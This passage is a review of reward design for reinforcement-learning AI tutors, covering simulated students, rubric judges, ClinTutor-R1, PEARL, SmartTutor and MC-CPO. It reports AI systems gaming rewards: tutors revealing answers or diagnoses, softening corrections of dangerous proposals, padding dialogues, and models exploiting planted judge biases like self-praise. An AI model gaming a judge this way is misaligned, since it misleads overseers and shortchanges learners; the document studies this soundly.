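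When a real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1, given a prompt adapted from the one for TutorRL's student, made the same mistake 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real chats did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even with a summary of the whole conversation, which could reveal the student's errors in advance, GPT-4.1 matched only 19% of the mistakes.

Predicting which mistake a child will make next is extremely hard, and the same child might make a different one on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how high a perfect student simulator would score. The mismatch in overall patterns is more worrying, because a simulator should be able to match those without predicting any one message. Real students averaged 4.1 words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 when it had an example chat to imitate. Prompted models also gave correct answers and asked for information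 too often, and they rarely went off topic or just acknowledged what the tutor had said. A tutor that trains with such simulated students gets very little practice with a child who types only "ok".

These results don't transfer directly to EDUARDO, whose student is a weaker model that isn't told to act confused. Its mistakes are genuine, which is an advantage over role-play, but a language model may get a problem wrong for different reasons than a 13-year-old does. It is also unusually willing. Its instructions mention the coming test and advise it to collaborate with the teacher, who has more experience in mathematics.

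Adak and colleagues list five common faults of simulated students, all of which make the tutor look better than it is. They include feigned confusion, knowledge the student isn't supposed to have, and a judge that favours the same things as the simulator. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), the validity of such simulators depends on stating explicitly what the learner knows and how it learns. EDUARDO measures what the student knows with 16 attempts, but has no model of learning beyond the text the student can see.

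The results for LearnLM, Google's model for education, suggest how misleading a simulation can be. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested two versions of it with their simulated student, the share of problems solved rose by only 1.5 and 4.3 percentage points, the two smallest gains of any tutor they tested. The untrained model that TutorRL started from produced a gain of 11.3 points.

Real students seem to have got more out of LearnLM. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages and approved the vast majority of them. Students tutored this way answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time (uncertainty range 61.1% to 71.2%), against 60.7% (55.8% to 65.4%) for students with a human tutor alone. The ranges overlap, so LearnLM may have been no better than the human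 tutors, but it doesn't look like the worst tutor available. The trial may have used a different version of LearnLM, and the supervisors could correct its mistakes.

Results like these from real students are scarce. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutoring that Adak and colleagues examined, ten measured learning in people, and only one of those measured transfer or delayed retention. The UK trial's measure would be easy to copy, because students have to answer the first question of the next unit anyway. The hospital could likewise record each trainee's first diagnosis on a new topic, before the tutor has helped with that topic.

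## Score the teaching itself when there is no answer key

A first diagnosis on a new topic is useful as a reward only if someone can mark it. When there is no answer key, a designer can instead reward the tutor for teaching in a way that ought to work. The standard might come from a theory of learning, a judge with a list of criteria, or the choices of students who did well. All of these rewards rest on the assumption that teaching which meets the standard causes learning.

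### Paying for difficulty

A common view is that exercises should be challenging but within reach. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, turn it into a reward for setting the hardest exercise a student can still solve:

r = y(a − a_min).

Here y is 1 if the student answers correctly and 0 if not, a is the difficulty of the exercise, and a_min is the difficulty of the easiest exercise available. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and increases with difficulty for a correct one.

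The Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, puts a student's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

Write d for a − a_min, so that the expected reward is d × p. Making the exercise slightly harder adds p per unit of difficulty, because each success pays more. It also costs d × p(1 − p), because success becomes less likely. The best exercise is where the two are equal:

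p = d × p(1 − p), which gives p = 1 − 1/d.

The implied target is therefore a 50% chance of success when d is 2, and about 69% when d is 3.2. The student for whom a given d is best has an ability of d + ln(d − 1) above the easiest exercise, which gives these targets:

| Student's ability above the easiest exercise | Best difficulty, d | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 36% |
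| 2 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.21 | 69% |
| 6 | 4.69 | 79% |

The weakest student in the table solves just over one exercise in five, while the strongest solves almost four in five. If the aim is to keep struggling students from giving up, the weakest student should have the higher success rate. The success rates come out this way because the policy gets almost no reward for easy exercises. The weakest student would solve the easiest exercise half the time, but the policy would get zero reward for assigning it.

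The target also depends on which exercises are in the collection. For a student of average ability, the formula implies a 47% success rate on ASSISTments 2015 and 73% on Pix, a French platform for digital skills. Both are among the four datasets that Girard and colleagues used. The main difference is that Pix's easiest exercises are much easier. Adding an exercise to ASSISTments that was one unit easier than its current easiest would raise the average student's target to about 59%, even if no student ever saw the new exercise.

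Girard and colleagues used past records, rather than a trial with students, to estimate the reward a new policy would have received. They gave more weight to exercises that the new policy would have chosen more often than the old system did. The best policies raised the estimated reward by 23.8% on ASSISTments 2015 and by 38.9% on Pix. But the model treats each student's ability as fixed, so it doesn't represent learning, and they say that the reward isn't a direct measure of learning gains.

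Even the target success rates may be wrong if the Rasch model fits badly. On an older ASSISTments dataset, the model predicted that its best policy would earn 21% more than the existing system, but an estimate based on students' actual answers put it 16% lower.

The reward is meant to capture "desirable difficulty", Elizabeth and Robert Bjork's term for difficulties that slow students down in practice but help them later. Mixing different kinds of problems is a good example, but the policy would receive a higher reward for grouping problems by kind, because students get more of them right during practice when they are grouped.

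### Paying for well-timed help

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, built a reward from several theories at once. Their policy controls a chatbot while a student reads a text and answers questions about it. Every five seconds it either keeps the chatbot locked or opens it for the rest of that task. The reward is the sum of five terms:

| Term | What the policy gets | Reason |
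|---|---|---|
| Success | A large bonus when the student completes the task | This is the goal of the lesson |
| Time | A small penalty at every step | Efficiency |
| Contrast | A bonus for opening the chatbot if the student had it on no earlier task, or for keeping it locked if they had it on every earlier task | Comparing approaches may help students reflect on how they learn |
| Struggle | A penalty for opening it before the student has got the current question wrong. After one or two wrong answers, opening it pays α × seconds spent on the task. After three or more, it pays β × seconds | Productive failure, the theory that struggling before getting help improves learning |
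| Early help | A penalty for opening it before a set time, larger the earlier it opens | Students may hand over their thinking too soon |

The struggle term could lead to a policy that helps too late. If a student gets a question wrong after 60 seconds, opening the chatbot then earns a reward of 60α. Waiting another minute raises that reward to 120α and adds only 12 time penalties, so the policy may do better by leaving the student stuck. Rotter and colleagues say this term should strongly penalise long failure without help, but their formula contains no such penalty. Their argument that only the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards matters holds for a single decision, but this policy maximises the total reward over many. They did tune the constants in simulations and a small pilot, which may have prevented the problem.

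They trained the policy on simulated students and then tried it with 105 university students. Each student worked through three short texts about social media and self-image, played an unrelated drawing game, and then took a test without AI.

| | Chatbot always open | Trained policy | Chatbot never open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests to the chatbot | 11.25 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Test score, out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
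| Answers correctly judged right or wrong by the student, out of 8 | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |

Students with the trained policy did significantly better on the test than students with an open chatbot (p = 0.014), but no better than students with no chatbot. The trained-policy and no-chatbot conditions were similar in practice, since 43% of the students with the trained policy never used the chatbot.

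The abstract nevertheless says that timed access works better than no access. That claim rests on students making fewer mistakes and working slightly faster during the tasks, and neither difference was significant after the researchers allowed for gender. The evidence that timed access works better than open access is more convincing, but everyone in a session got the same condition and there were only nine sessions, so differences between sessions could explain some of the advantage. The experimenter also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever it was available, which may have made open access more harmful than usual.

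The trained policy therefore earned a higher reward than both alternatives, but the test results supported only one of those rankings. Rotter and colleagues also didn't compare the policy with a simple rule, such as opening the chatbot after two wrong answers, so it isn't clear what the training contributed.

One student reported being tempted to answer wrongly on purpose to unlock the chatbot. The struggle term can't tell deliberate mistakes from real ones.

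### PEARL and its eight scores

A rubric judge can score things that a formula can't, such as whether a hint suits a confused student. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, used one to train a mathematics tutor on simulated students. After each dialogue, the judge scores the tutor on eight dimensions:

- accuracy;
- not leaking the answer;
- completing the lesson;
- keeping the mental load manageable;
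- guiding with questions;
- prompting the student to reflect;
- adapting to the student;
- emotional support.

If the judge decides that the tutor stopped before finishing the lesson, a gate sets all eight scores to zero. Leaking the answer lowers only one of them, whereas in EDUARDO it triggered a fixed penalty.

Training initially lengthened the dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, while the average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100. More rounds give a tutor more chances to ask questions and prompt reflection. Chang and colleagues then added a small penalty for each turn beyond the shortest completed dialogue on the same problem. This cut the average from 15.0 rounds to 6.9, and the score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9. So most of the extra rounds had not been needed to get a high score from the judge.

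A tutor trained on a judge's scores should do well with that judge, so the researchers also used an outside model and experienced teachers who didn't know which tutor was which:

| Evaluator | PEARL | The model it started from | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's own judge | 92.9 | 79.6 | 91.8 | 93.9 |
| Outside judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 84.2 | 69.1 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Teachers preferring PEARL to this tutor | | 66% | 43% | 41% |

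The tutor improved on the starting model in every row, so it did more than exploit quirks of its own judge. But PEARL's judge ranked the tutor above GPT-5.1, while the outside judge and the teachers ranked it below. The outside judge isn't fully independent, because an earlier Gemini model labelled the examples used to train PEARL's judge.

The judge agreed with teachers on 82.0% of 300 pairs of dialogues. Agreement was 94.3% when one dialogue was clearly better but only 69.3% when the two were close. The lower figure probably matters more for training, because training compares eight attempts by the same tutor at the same problem.

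None of this involved real students. The teachers' preferences are evidence that PEARL's teaching looks better to professionals, but Chang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether higher rewards lead to learning.

### A tutor for ward rounds

In *ClinTutor-R1* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), He, Yang and colleagues trained a tutor close to the one the hospital wants. It leads a group of medical students through a case, using text and still images such as X-rays. Before each message, it writes private notes on every student and on the group.

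When an early reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis, much as TutorRL did without a penalty. Under another early reward, which emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections after a student proposed something dangerous. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

The final reward has three axes:

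- **Structure:** whether the private notes have the required form and follow the lesson plan, and whether the message is an open question to the whole group.
- **Analysis:** whether the notes assess each student accurately and identify the group's disagreements and blind spots.
- **Clinical accuracy and safety:** whether the facts are right and the guidance avoids anything that could harm a patient.

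The reward is the sum of several scores, most of them given by a judge model. If the score for facts, safety or the format of the notes is negative, a veto replaces the total with −15. The veto applied to 8–12% of the tutor's attempts early in training and fewer than 2% later. Without it, the tutor's safety score in a simulated test fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while its scores for teaching and group management barely changed. The veto penalizes badly formatted notes as severely as dangerous advice, which helps keep the software working but doesn't reflect how much each matters in teaching.

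GPT-4.1 gave ClinTutor-R1 an average score of 8.35 in simulated ward rounds, compared with 6.96 for the model ClinTutor-R1 was trained from and 8.36 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 used marking criteria close to those of the reward. Three medical education experts also read 100 dialogues and rated ClinTutor-R1's teaching above that of o3, an older OpenAI model (8.84 against 8.30).

He and colleagues then had 200 medical students, from junior undergraduates to senior interns, use the tutors online and rate them out of 10:

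| | ClinTutor-R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional quality | 8.89 | 8.66 |
| Interaction | 8.25 | 8.55 |
| Would recommend | 8.70 | 8.04 |

The study reports only ratings and did not test the students' reasoning, so it did not measure learning. The ratings suggest that medical students would be willing to use the tutor. In Deslauriers and colleagues' experiment, though, physics students gave higher ratings to the classes in which they learned less.

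The closest thing to a measure of learning was a test with simulated students. The researchers gave one student in each group of four a mistaken belief, and counted a success if that student admitted the error and corrected it in the next turn. ClinTutor-R1 succeeded in 88.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 81.5%. This is a useful check that the tutor detects dangerous errors. But the simulated students are language models, which often change their answers when questioned, and a real trainee who agrees with the tutor may still make the same mistake next week.

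### How models exploit a judge

It is usually hard to tell whether a rising rubric score reflects better work or a quirk of the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known quirk to the reward. They trained a small language model on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases or self-praise. They tracked the ordinary score separately as their measure of quality.

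They tried each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight cases, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model didn't discover the bonus during training.

The model began exploiting a feature sooner when that feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction task, it began exploiting the favoured words around step 116, the format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and self-praise was much less common in good answers. If tutoring works the same way, a judge that overvalues questions or phrases like "explain your reasoning" would be especially easy to exploit, because good tutors use both.

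Training with the planted bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a benchmark of health questions from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bonus raised it to 47.4.

A second judge may not catch the problem. After self-praise training on the instruction task, the model scored 23.7 for following instructions, compared with 33.3 after ordinary training. But it scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, on a general benchmark that another language model marks. Wang and colleagues suspect that some learned habits also earn higher marks from that judge.

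Because the researchers planted these biases, the results don't show how common such biases are in the judges used to train tutors. But PEARL's growing dialogues and ClinTutor-R1's excessive politeness suggest that tutors can find such weaknesses even when nobody planted them.

### Learning the reward from good students

In apprenticeship learning, the designer collects examples of good decisions and trains a policy to make similar ones, rather than writing a reward by hand. This assumes that the people who made those decisions were pursuing a sensible goal.

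In *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies*, Islam, Yang and colleagues took their examples from students. Undergraduates using a probability tutor chose whether to solve each of 12 problems alone, study a worked solution, or work through it with the tutor. The researchers kept the records of 53 of the 128 students as examples of good choices. To qualify, a student had to move up from one third of the class to a higher third between the pre-test and post-test, or stay in the top third.

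This selection doesn't show that the choices were good. Of the 53 students, 22 were in the top third both times, and they might have done well whatever they chose. Others may have moved into a higher third by luck. Only 14 started in the bottom third, so the policy has few examples from the students who most need help.

Students may also want different things. One might want to understand probability and another to finish quickly, and a policy that imitates both could suit neither. Islam and colleagues therefore sort students into groups while learning how each group chooses:

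1. Start with a random policy for each group.
2. Calculate how probable each student's choices would be under each group's policy.
3. Retrain each group's policy, giving more weight to students who probably belong to that group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

The method found four groups, of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students. It predicted 79.5% of choices in records it hadn't trained on, compared with 73.7% for a similar method that used one policy for everyone. When the researchers trained it on 24 students from one year, it predicted 74.5% of the choices made by the next year's 29 students.

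The students' choices therefore differed in consistent ways. That doesn't prove that their goals differed, because students with the same goal may have different habits. The groups showed no significant difference in test scores, learning gains or time spent. The researchers point out that this is unsurprising, since everyone in the sample had done well.

They also compared their method with two policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, one rewarded for learning gain and the other for both learning gain and speed. These matched the students' choices only 37.6% and 29.6% of the time, about as often as guessing among three options would. This is weak evidence against the policies, because they were meant to teach students rather than imitate them, and a tutor that knew better than its students would often disagree with their choices.

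Islam's doctoral thesis, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), extends the method to students whose goals change during a session and to examples of mixed quality. Adding weaker examples made the predictions worse unless the method ranked the examples by quality.

The thesis also describes a classroom trial, which is much better evidence. Students made their own choices, and a policy trained on earlier students' examples intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. These students scored significantly higher on the post-test than students whose problems followed an expert-designed scheme that didn't adapt to them. After adjustment for pre-test scores, they also did better than students whose policy was trained on far more data to maximise a reward.

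Imitation can therefore produce a tutor that helps real students, but the reason is less clear. The imitating policy overrode students less than half as often as the reward-trained one, so students may have benefited from making more of their own decisions rather than from better advice.

### Does teaching that looks good cause learning?

Researchers measured what real students learned from only two of the systems described here, the chatbot policy and the imitating tutor. Both did better than at least one alternative, but neither trial isolated the effect of the features meant to make the teaching good. Rotter and colleagues call for experiments that remove one term of the reward at a time.

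Checking that a judge's scores predict later test results isn't enough to show that they measure teaching, because the judge also reads the student's half of the conversation. Suppose strong trainees explain their reasoning clearly no matter who teaches them, so the judge gives their dialogues 8 out of 10 and those of weak trainees 5. Six months later, the strong trainees score 80% on a test and the weak ones 60%. The judge's scores separate the two groups perfectly, even if the tutor taught nobody anything. A policy trained on those scores might learn to make weak trainees sound like strong ones, for example by suggesting phrases for them to repeat.

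Rubrics also favor particular answers to unsettled questions about teaching. ClinTutor-R1 gets credit for asking the group an open question but not for making a statement, even if no student has heard of the disease. PEARL's criteria allow a direct explanation once a student has tried and is still stuck. Islam and colleagues cite research in which students moved from fully worked examples to partly worked ones and then to solving problems alone. Those students did better on a post-test than students who went straight from examples to problems. A judge that rewarded only questions would mark down the first two stages.

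The hospital could test its rubric by training two tutors, one with the criteria for questioning and reflection and one without, and assigning trainees to them at random. If both groups diagnose new patients equally well without help four weeks later, those criteria probably aren't contributing much to diagnosis. The criteria for accuracy and safety don't need this justification, because a tutor that teaches a dangerous dose is a bad tutor even if its trainees' average score goes up.

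## Combine several goals with weights, gates or limits

The hospital wants trainees to diagnose new patients without help, order sensible tests and keep making their own attempts. It also wants the tutor never to give dangerous advice. Reinforcement learning maximises one number, so the designer has to combine these goals into one reward or enforce some of them separately.

In the table, J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns, and C(π) is its average total of something the designer wants to keep low, such as the times it gives a student the answer.

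| Method | Formula | What the policy can trade away |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + ... | Any goal, at the rate the weights set |
| Pareto front | Keep π unless another policy is at least as good on every goal and better on one | Nothing, because a person makes the final choice |
| Gate | R if every check passes, a fixed penalty if not | Some risk of failing a check, for a higher reward when it passes |
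| Limit | Maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d | Anything, until C(π) reaches d |
| Mask | Probability 0 for every forbidden action | Nothing that would need a forbidden action |

### What each method allows

Suppose the hospital scores diagnosis and test ordering out of 100 and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Ten points on diagnosis are then worth 15 on test ordering, so training will push the policy toward gaining ten points on diagnosis even if it loses 14 on test ordering. That is fine if the hospital accepts this trade-off, but few people could say in advance what trade-off they would accept.

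The weights can change over time. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) describes a tutor for physical skills that shifts weight towards whichever of its three goals have the largest losses. This could stop the tutor from neglecting one goal for long, but it makes total rewards from different times hard to compare.

A Pareto front shows the choice more openly. Suppose tutor A's trainees score 90 on diagnosis and 40 on test ordering, tutor B's score 62 on both, and tutor C's score 40 and 90. No tutor beats another on both goals, so all three are on the front. The hospital might well choose B, but no set of weights would rank it first. If the weights add up to 1, B's weighted score is always 62, and at least one of the others gets 65 or more.

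If the tutor maximises diagnosis under a limit that test ordering must reach 60, B is the best of the three. But limits usually apply to an average, so a policy could teach 60% of trainees as A does and 40% as C does, averaging 70 on diagnosis and exactly 60 on test ordering. Most trainees would still order tests badly, so the hospital would need to apply the limit to each trainee.

A standard way to train under a limit is to maximise

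J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Training raises λ while C(π) is above the limit d and lowers it, though never below zero, while C(π) is below d. This is still a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the limit and training finds the weight. A senior doctor would probably find it easier to judge whether giving away the answer in 5% of dialogues is acceptable than to judge how many correct diagnoses one giveaway is worth.

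Gates avoid the need to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, but the size of the penalty still matters. In EDUARDO, a dialogue that fails a gate gets −0.2. Suppose a careful style of tutoring always passes and scores 0.33, while a riskier style scores 0.80 when it passes but fails 40% of the time. The riskier style averages 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.40, so training will push the tutor toward it. Any penalty larger than about 0.38 would reverse that. Failing a gate should also score lower than any passing dialogue can. In EDUARDO, if a student drops from 12 correct attempts to 8, the tutor gets −0.25, which is worse than the score for failing a gate.

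A policy that nearly always fails a gate has little to learn from. Before training, one of the models that Macina and colleagues used revealed the solution in 98% of dialogues. Training with the same gate settings as their other models still reduced this to 32%.

Designers can combine these methods. He and colleagues, for example, used a weighted teaching score but let a veto on unsafe advice override it. Masking forbidden actions is the strictest option, but the software has to recognise them before the tutor takes them. That is easy if the tutor picks from a short list of actions and hard if it writes its own messages.

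### Paying for what can be measured

None of these methods can reward a goal that nobody measures, and rewarding the measured goals can worsen results on the unmeasured ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) works out when this happens with employees. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking.

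In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The best bonus for each unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on teaching basic skills and thinking skills, respectively. The C terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each unit added to basic skills. The denominator lowers the bonus when the teacher dislikes risk (r) and the test is noisy (σ²).

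For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1. Suppose extra effort is worth 1 on basic skills and 2 on thinking, and each unit of effort added to basic skills takes half a unit from thinking. Then the best bonus is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If effort on thinking is worth 3, the best bonus is −0.5, so the school should pay less when scores rise. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher than 1.

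Holmström and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best, even when one task can be measured well, if another essential task cannot be measured. This relies on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. A policy trained from scratch has no such tendency, and a constant reward would teach it nothing. A language model is more like the teacher, because it starts with habits from earlier training, some of them useful. Further training can remove these habits, as it did when EDUARDO's requests for independent work fell to zero.

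Besides lowering the bonus, an employer can restrict what the worker does or divide up the job. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes his shift from models of performance pay towards these broader tools. In the 1991 model, the employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The hospital could likewise have the tutor teach diagnosis and a senior doctor teach physical examination, and cap tutoring hours to protect time for examining patients.

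In the model, the employer may also be right to ban the more valuable of two side activities if workers would spend too much time on it. Encouragement from a tutor could be such an activity, since it helps in small amounts but is easy to overuse if the reward counts engagement.

### The SmartTutor simulation

*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) compares weights and limits in SmartTutor, a simulated tutor that teaches 27 Python programming concepts. At each step, the tutor chooses one of eight actions, and the simulation updates the learner's mastery and engagement. The researchers gave each action a "cognitive demand" from 0 to 1, based on theories of how actively students have to think.

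They trained agents under four conditions:

- **Engagement only:** the reward is engagement.
- **Mastery only:** the reward is mastery.
- **Mixed:** the reward is 0.3 × engagement + 0.5 × mastery + 0.2 × appropriateness, a score for whether the action suits the learner.
- **Mixed with limits:** the reward is the same, but the agent also has to respect prerequisites and a minimum level of demand.

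Each condition had ten sessions with each of three kinds of simulated learner (struggling, average and advanced). The 120 sessions had 150 interactions each, for a total of 18,000.

| Action | Demand | Engagement only | Mastery only | Mixed | Mixed with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 0.0 | 25.8% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Explain simply | 0.2 | 16.6% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Give a hint | 0.3 | 26.8% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
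| Explain in detail | 0.4 | 3.3% | 40.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Assess knowledge | 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Give an example | 0.5 | 20.6% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 18.4% |
| Assign an exercise | 0.8 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Set a challenge | 1.0 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 8.6% |

Encouragement raises engagement more than any other action but never raises mastery. The agent rewarded for a weighted mix of goals chose encouragement in almost a third of interactions, more often than the agent rewarded only for engagement, even though mastery had the largest weight in the mix.

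### Why half the weight was not half the reward

This happens because the program multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before applying the weights. Encouragement can raise engagement by 0.8, which earns the mixed agent 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72. A typical mastery step, which Olukola and Rahimi put at about 0.01, earns 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50. Encouragement therefore earns more reward than a typical mastery step, unless the teaching action also raises engagement by about a quarter of a point.

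Olukola and Rahimi give a similar explanation but leave out the factor of 3, so they put encouragement's contribution at 0.24. That is less than half of what a typical mastery step earns, so it wouldn't explain the result.

The actual gains in mastery per step were even smaller. Across the three kinds of learner, the mixed agent raised average mastery by about 0.0127 per session. Summed over 27 concepts and divided by 150 interactions, that is about 0.0023 per step. Mastery contributed about 17 of the 78 reward points the agent earned per session, or 22%, despite its weight of 50%. CK-12's weights were misleading in a similar way. A designer can catch this by recording how much each term contributes during a trial run, and correct it by rescaling the terms.

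The difference between 25.8% and 32.6% may be due to chance, and Olukola and Rahimi report no significance test for it. In a related condition, described below, some sessions consisted almost entirely of one action. If that also happened here, two more sessions dominated by encouragement, out of 30, would explain the gap. The finding that mixed weights did not eliminate the problem is more reliable.

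### Four limits and a severity index

Olukola and Rahimi define safe teaching by four limits:

1. **Prerequisites:** the tutor teaches a concept only when the learner's mastery of everything it depends on is at least 0.5.
2. **Progress:** over any ten interactions, average mastery of the concepts the learner is ready for rises by at least 0.0023.
3. **Demand:** over any ten interactions, average demand is at least 0.4.
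4. **Coupling:** total engagement reward is at most 1.2 times total mastery reward, after the researchers put both on the same scale.

They enforced the limits on prerequisites and demand during training, for the last agent only. They calculated progress and coupling from the logs afterwards. Their first guess for the progress limit, 0.02, was so strict that every agent broke it all the time. They replaced it with a value that the mastery-only agent would meet about 75% of the time.

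The severity index then combines reward with broken limits:

index = (V / V_max) × √((v₂² + v₃² + v₄²) / 3).

V is the agent's total reward, V_max is the highest total of the four agents, and v₂, v₃ and v₄ are how often the agent broke the limits on progress, demand and coupling. A high index means the agent collected a lot of reward while often breaking the limits.

| | Engagement only | Mastery only | Mixed | Mixed with limits |
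|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke progress limit | 53.8% | 25.0% | 51.7% | 21.4% |
| Broke demand limit | 70.8% | 39.1% | 58.0% | 5.8% |
| Broke coupling limit | 67.7% | 32.9% | 70.4% | 34.5% |
| Severity index | 0.645 | 0.105 | 0.317 | 0.102 |
| Average gain in mastery | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

Limits reduced the mixed agent's index by about two-thirds. Olukola and Rahimi conclude that, at least in this simulation, reward design alone may not be enough to keep a tutor's behaviour aligned with learning.

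### Did the limits make the difference?

The researchers designed encouragement to teach nothing, so an agent rewarded for engagement was bound to waste some turns on it. They call this a worst case and note that timely encouragement may help real students persist. Their simulated learners have no realistic motivation or fatigue, so encouragement could not help them.

The index also counts violations of limits the researchers chose themselves, and they forced only one agent to obey the demand limit. That agent's low score on the demand limit mostly shows that the enforcement worked. But it also broke the progress and coupling limits, which the researchers did not enforce, about half as often as the mixed agent.

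A bigger problem is that the index seems to compare rewards in different units. The mastery-only agent's total, 47.5, matches its mastery gains multiplied by 100, while V_max is the engagement-only agent's engagement total. Multiplying mastery by 300 instead would have left the mastery-only agent's behavior much the same but raised its index from 0.105 to about 0.31.

Mastery itself is a better measure. For each kind of learner, mastery gains with the mixed agent and the agent with limits did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, but each comparison used only ten sessions per agent. Pooling the reported averages and standard deviations gives the agent with limits an advantage of about 0.005, more than three standard errors, so the limits probably did improve learning in the simulation.

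The mastery-only agent, with no engagement in its reward and no limits, did as well as the agent with limits. This counts against the conclusion about reward design. A real tutor can't use that reward directly, because it can only estimate mastery.

The study also lacks a comparison with random choice. Picking the eight actions at random would use each one 12.5% of the time and give an average demand of 0.46. The agent with limits used encouragement 12.2% of the time and had an average demand of 0.43. Its mix of actions is close enough to random that it's unclear how much of its success came from learning what to do, rather than from being unable to repeat a bad choice.

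Olukola and Rahimi tested removing one limit at a time. Without the demand limit, the index rose to 0.264 and some sessions consisted almost entirely of one action, such as 140 examples in 150 interactions. Without the prerequisite limit, the index rose to 0.240 and the agent broke the demand limit in 60.4% of cases, though that limit was supposedly still in force. The researchers attribute the violations to less varied actions, but a working demand limit should have prevented them anyway. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the two limits.

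### Training inside the limits

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, built all four kinds of limit into training. The name stands for mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation. The reward is engagement alone, so the limits have to do all the work of protecting learning:

1. Mask every concept whose prerequisites the learner hasn't mastered.
2. Teach with the remaining concepts, and record engagement and three costs: too little progress, too little demand, and engagement without a gain in mastery.
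3. Change the policy to increase engagement minus λ₂, λ₃ and λ₄ times the three costs.
4. Raise the λ for each cost above its limit and lower it for each cost below, more slowly than the policy changes.

A small example shows why training an agent within limits may work better than correcting it afterward. One action earns 1 point but breaks a limit, and the other earns 0.6 and teaches something. An unconstrained agent takes the forbidden action 99.9% of the time. When the researchers blocked that action after training, the agent rarely did anything else, so it earned close to zero. MC-CPO, which trains within the limits, learned the permitted action and earned 0.6. But a filter that replaced forbidden actions with the best permitted one would also earn 0.6, so the example is mainly evidence against crude filters. In a longer example with five concepts, MC-CPO still chose the useless action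 30% of the time, compared with 93% for the unconstrained agent.

With 25 simulated concepts, MC-CPO stayed within all its limits in eight of ten runs, and the other methods did so in none.

The researchers then built simulations from the records of two tutoring platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese mathematics platform (the XES3G5M dataset). The records supplied the concepts and their prerequisites. The agents taught only simulated learners, though the researchers call this real-world validation.

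| | Junyi: unconstrained | Junyi: MC-CPO | XES3G5M: unconstrained | XES3G5M: MC-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 30.21 | 29.27 | 34.64 | 32.26 |
| Mastery gain per session | 0.729 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 1.226 |
| Cost: too little progress | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| Cost: too little demand | 12.378 | 12.378 | 19.019 | 9.693 |
| Cost: engagement without mastery | 23.920 | 22.283 | 27.138 | 22.564 |
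| Runs within all limits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

On Junyi, MC-CPO had 3% less engagement but an 18% larger gain in mastery. On XES3G5M, it had 7% less engagement but a 54% larger gain. Most schools would probably accept this tradeoff if a real tutor could achieve it.

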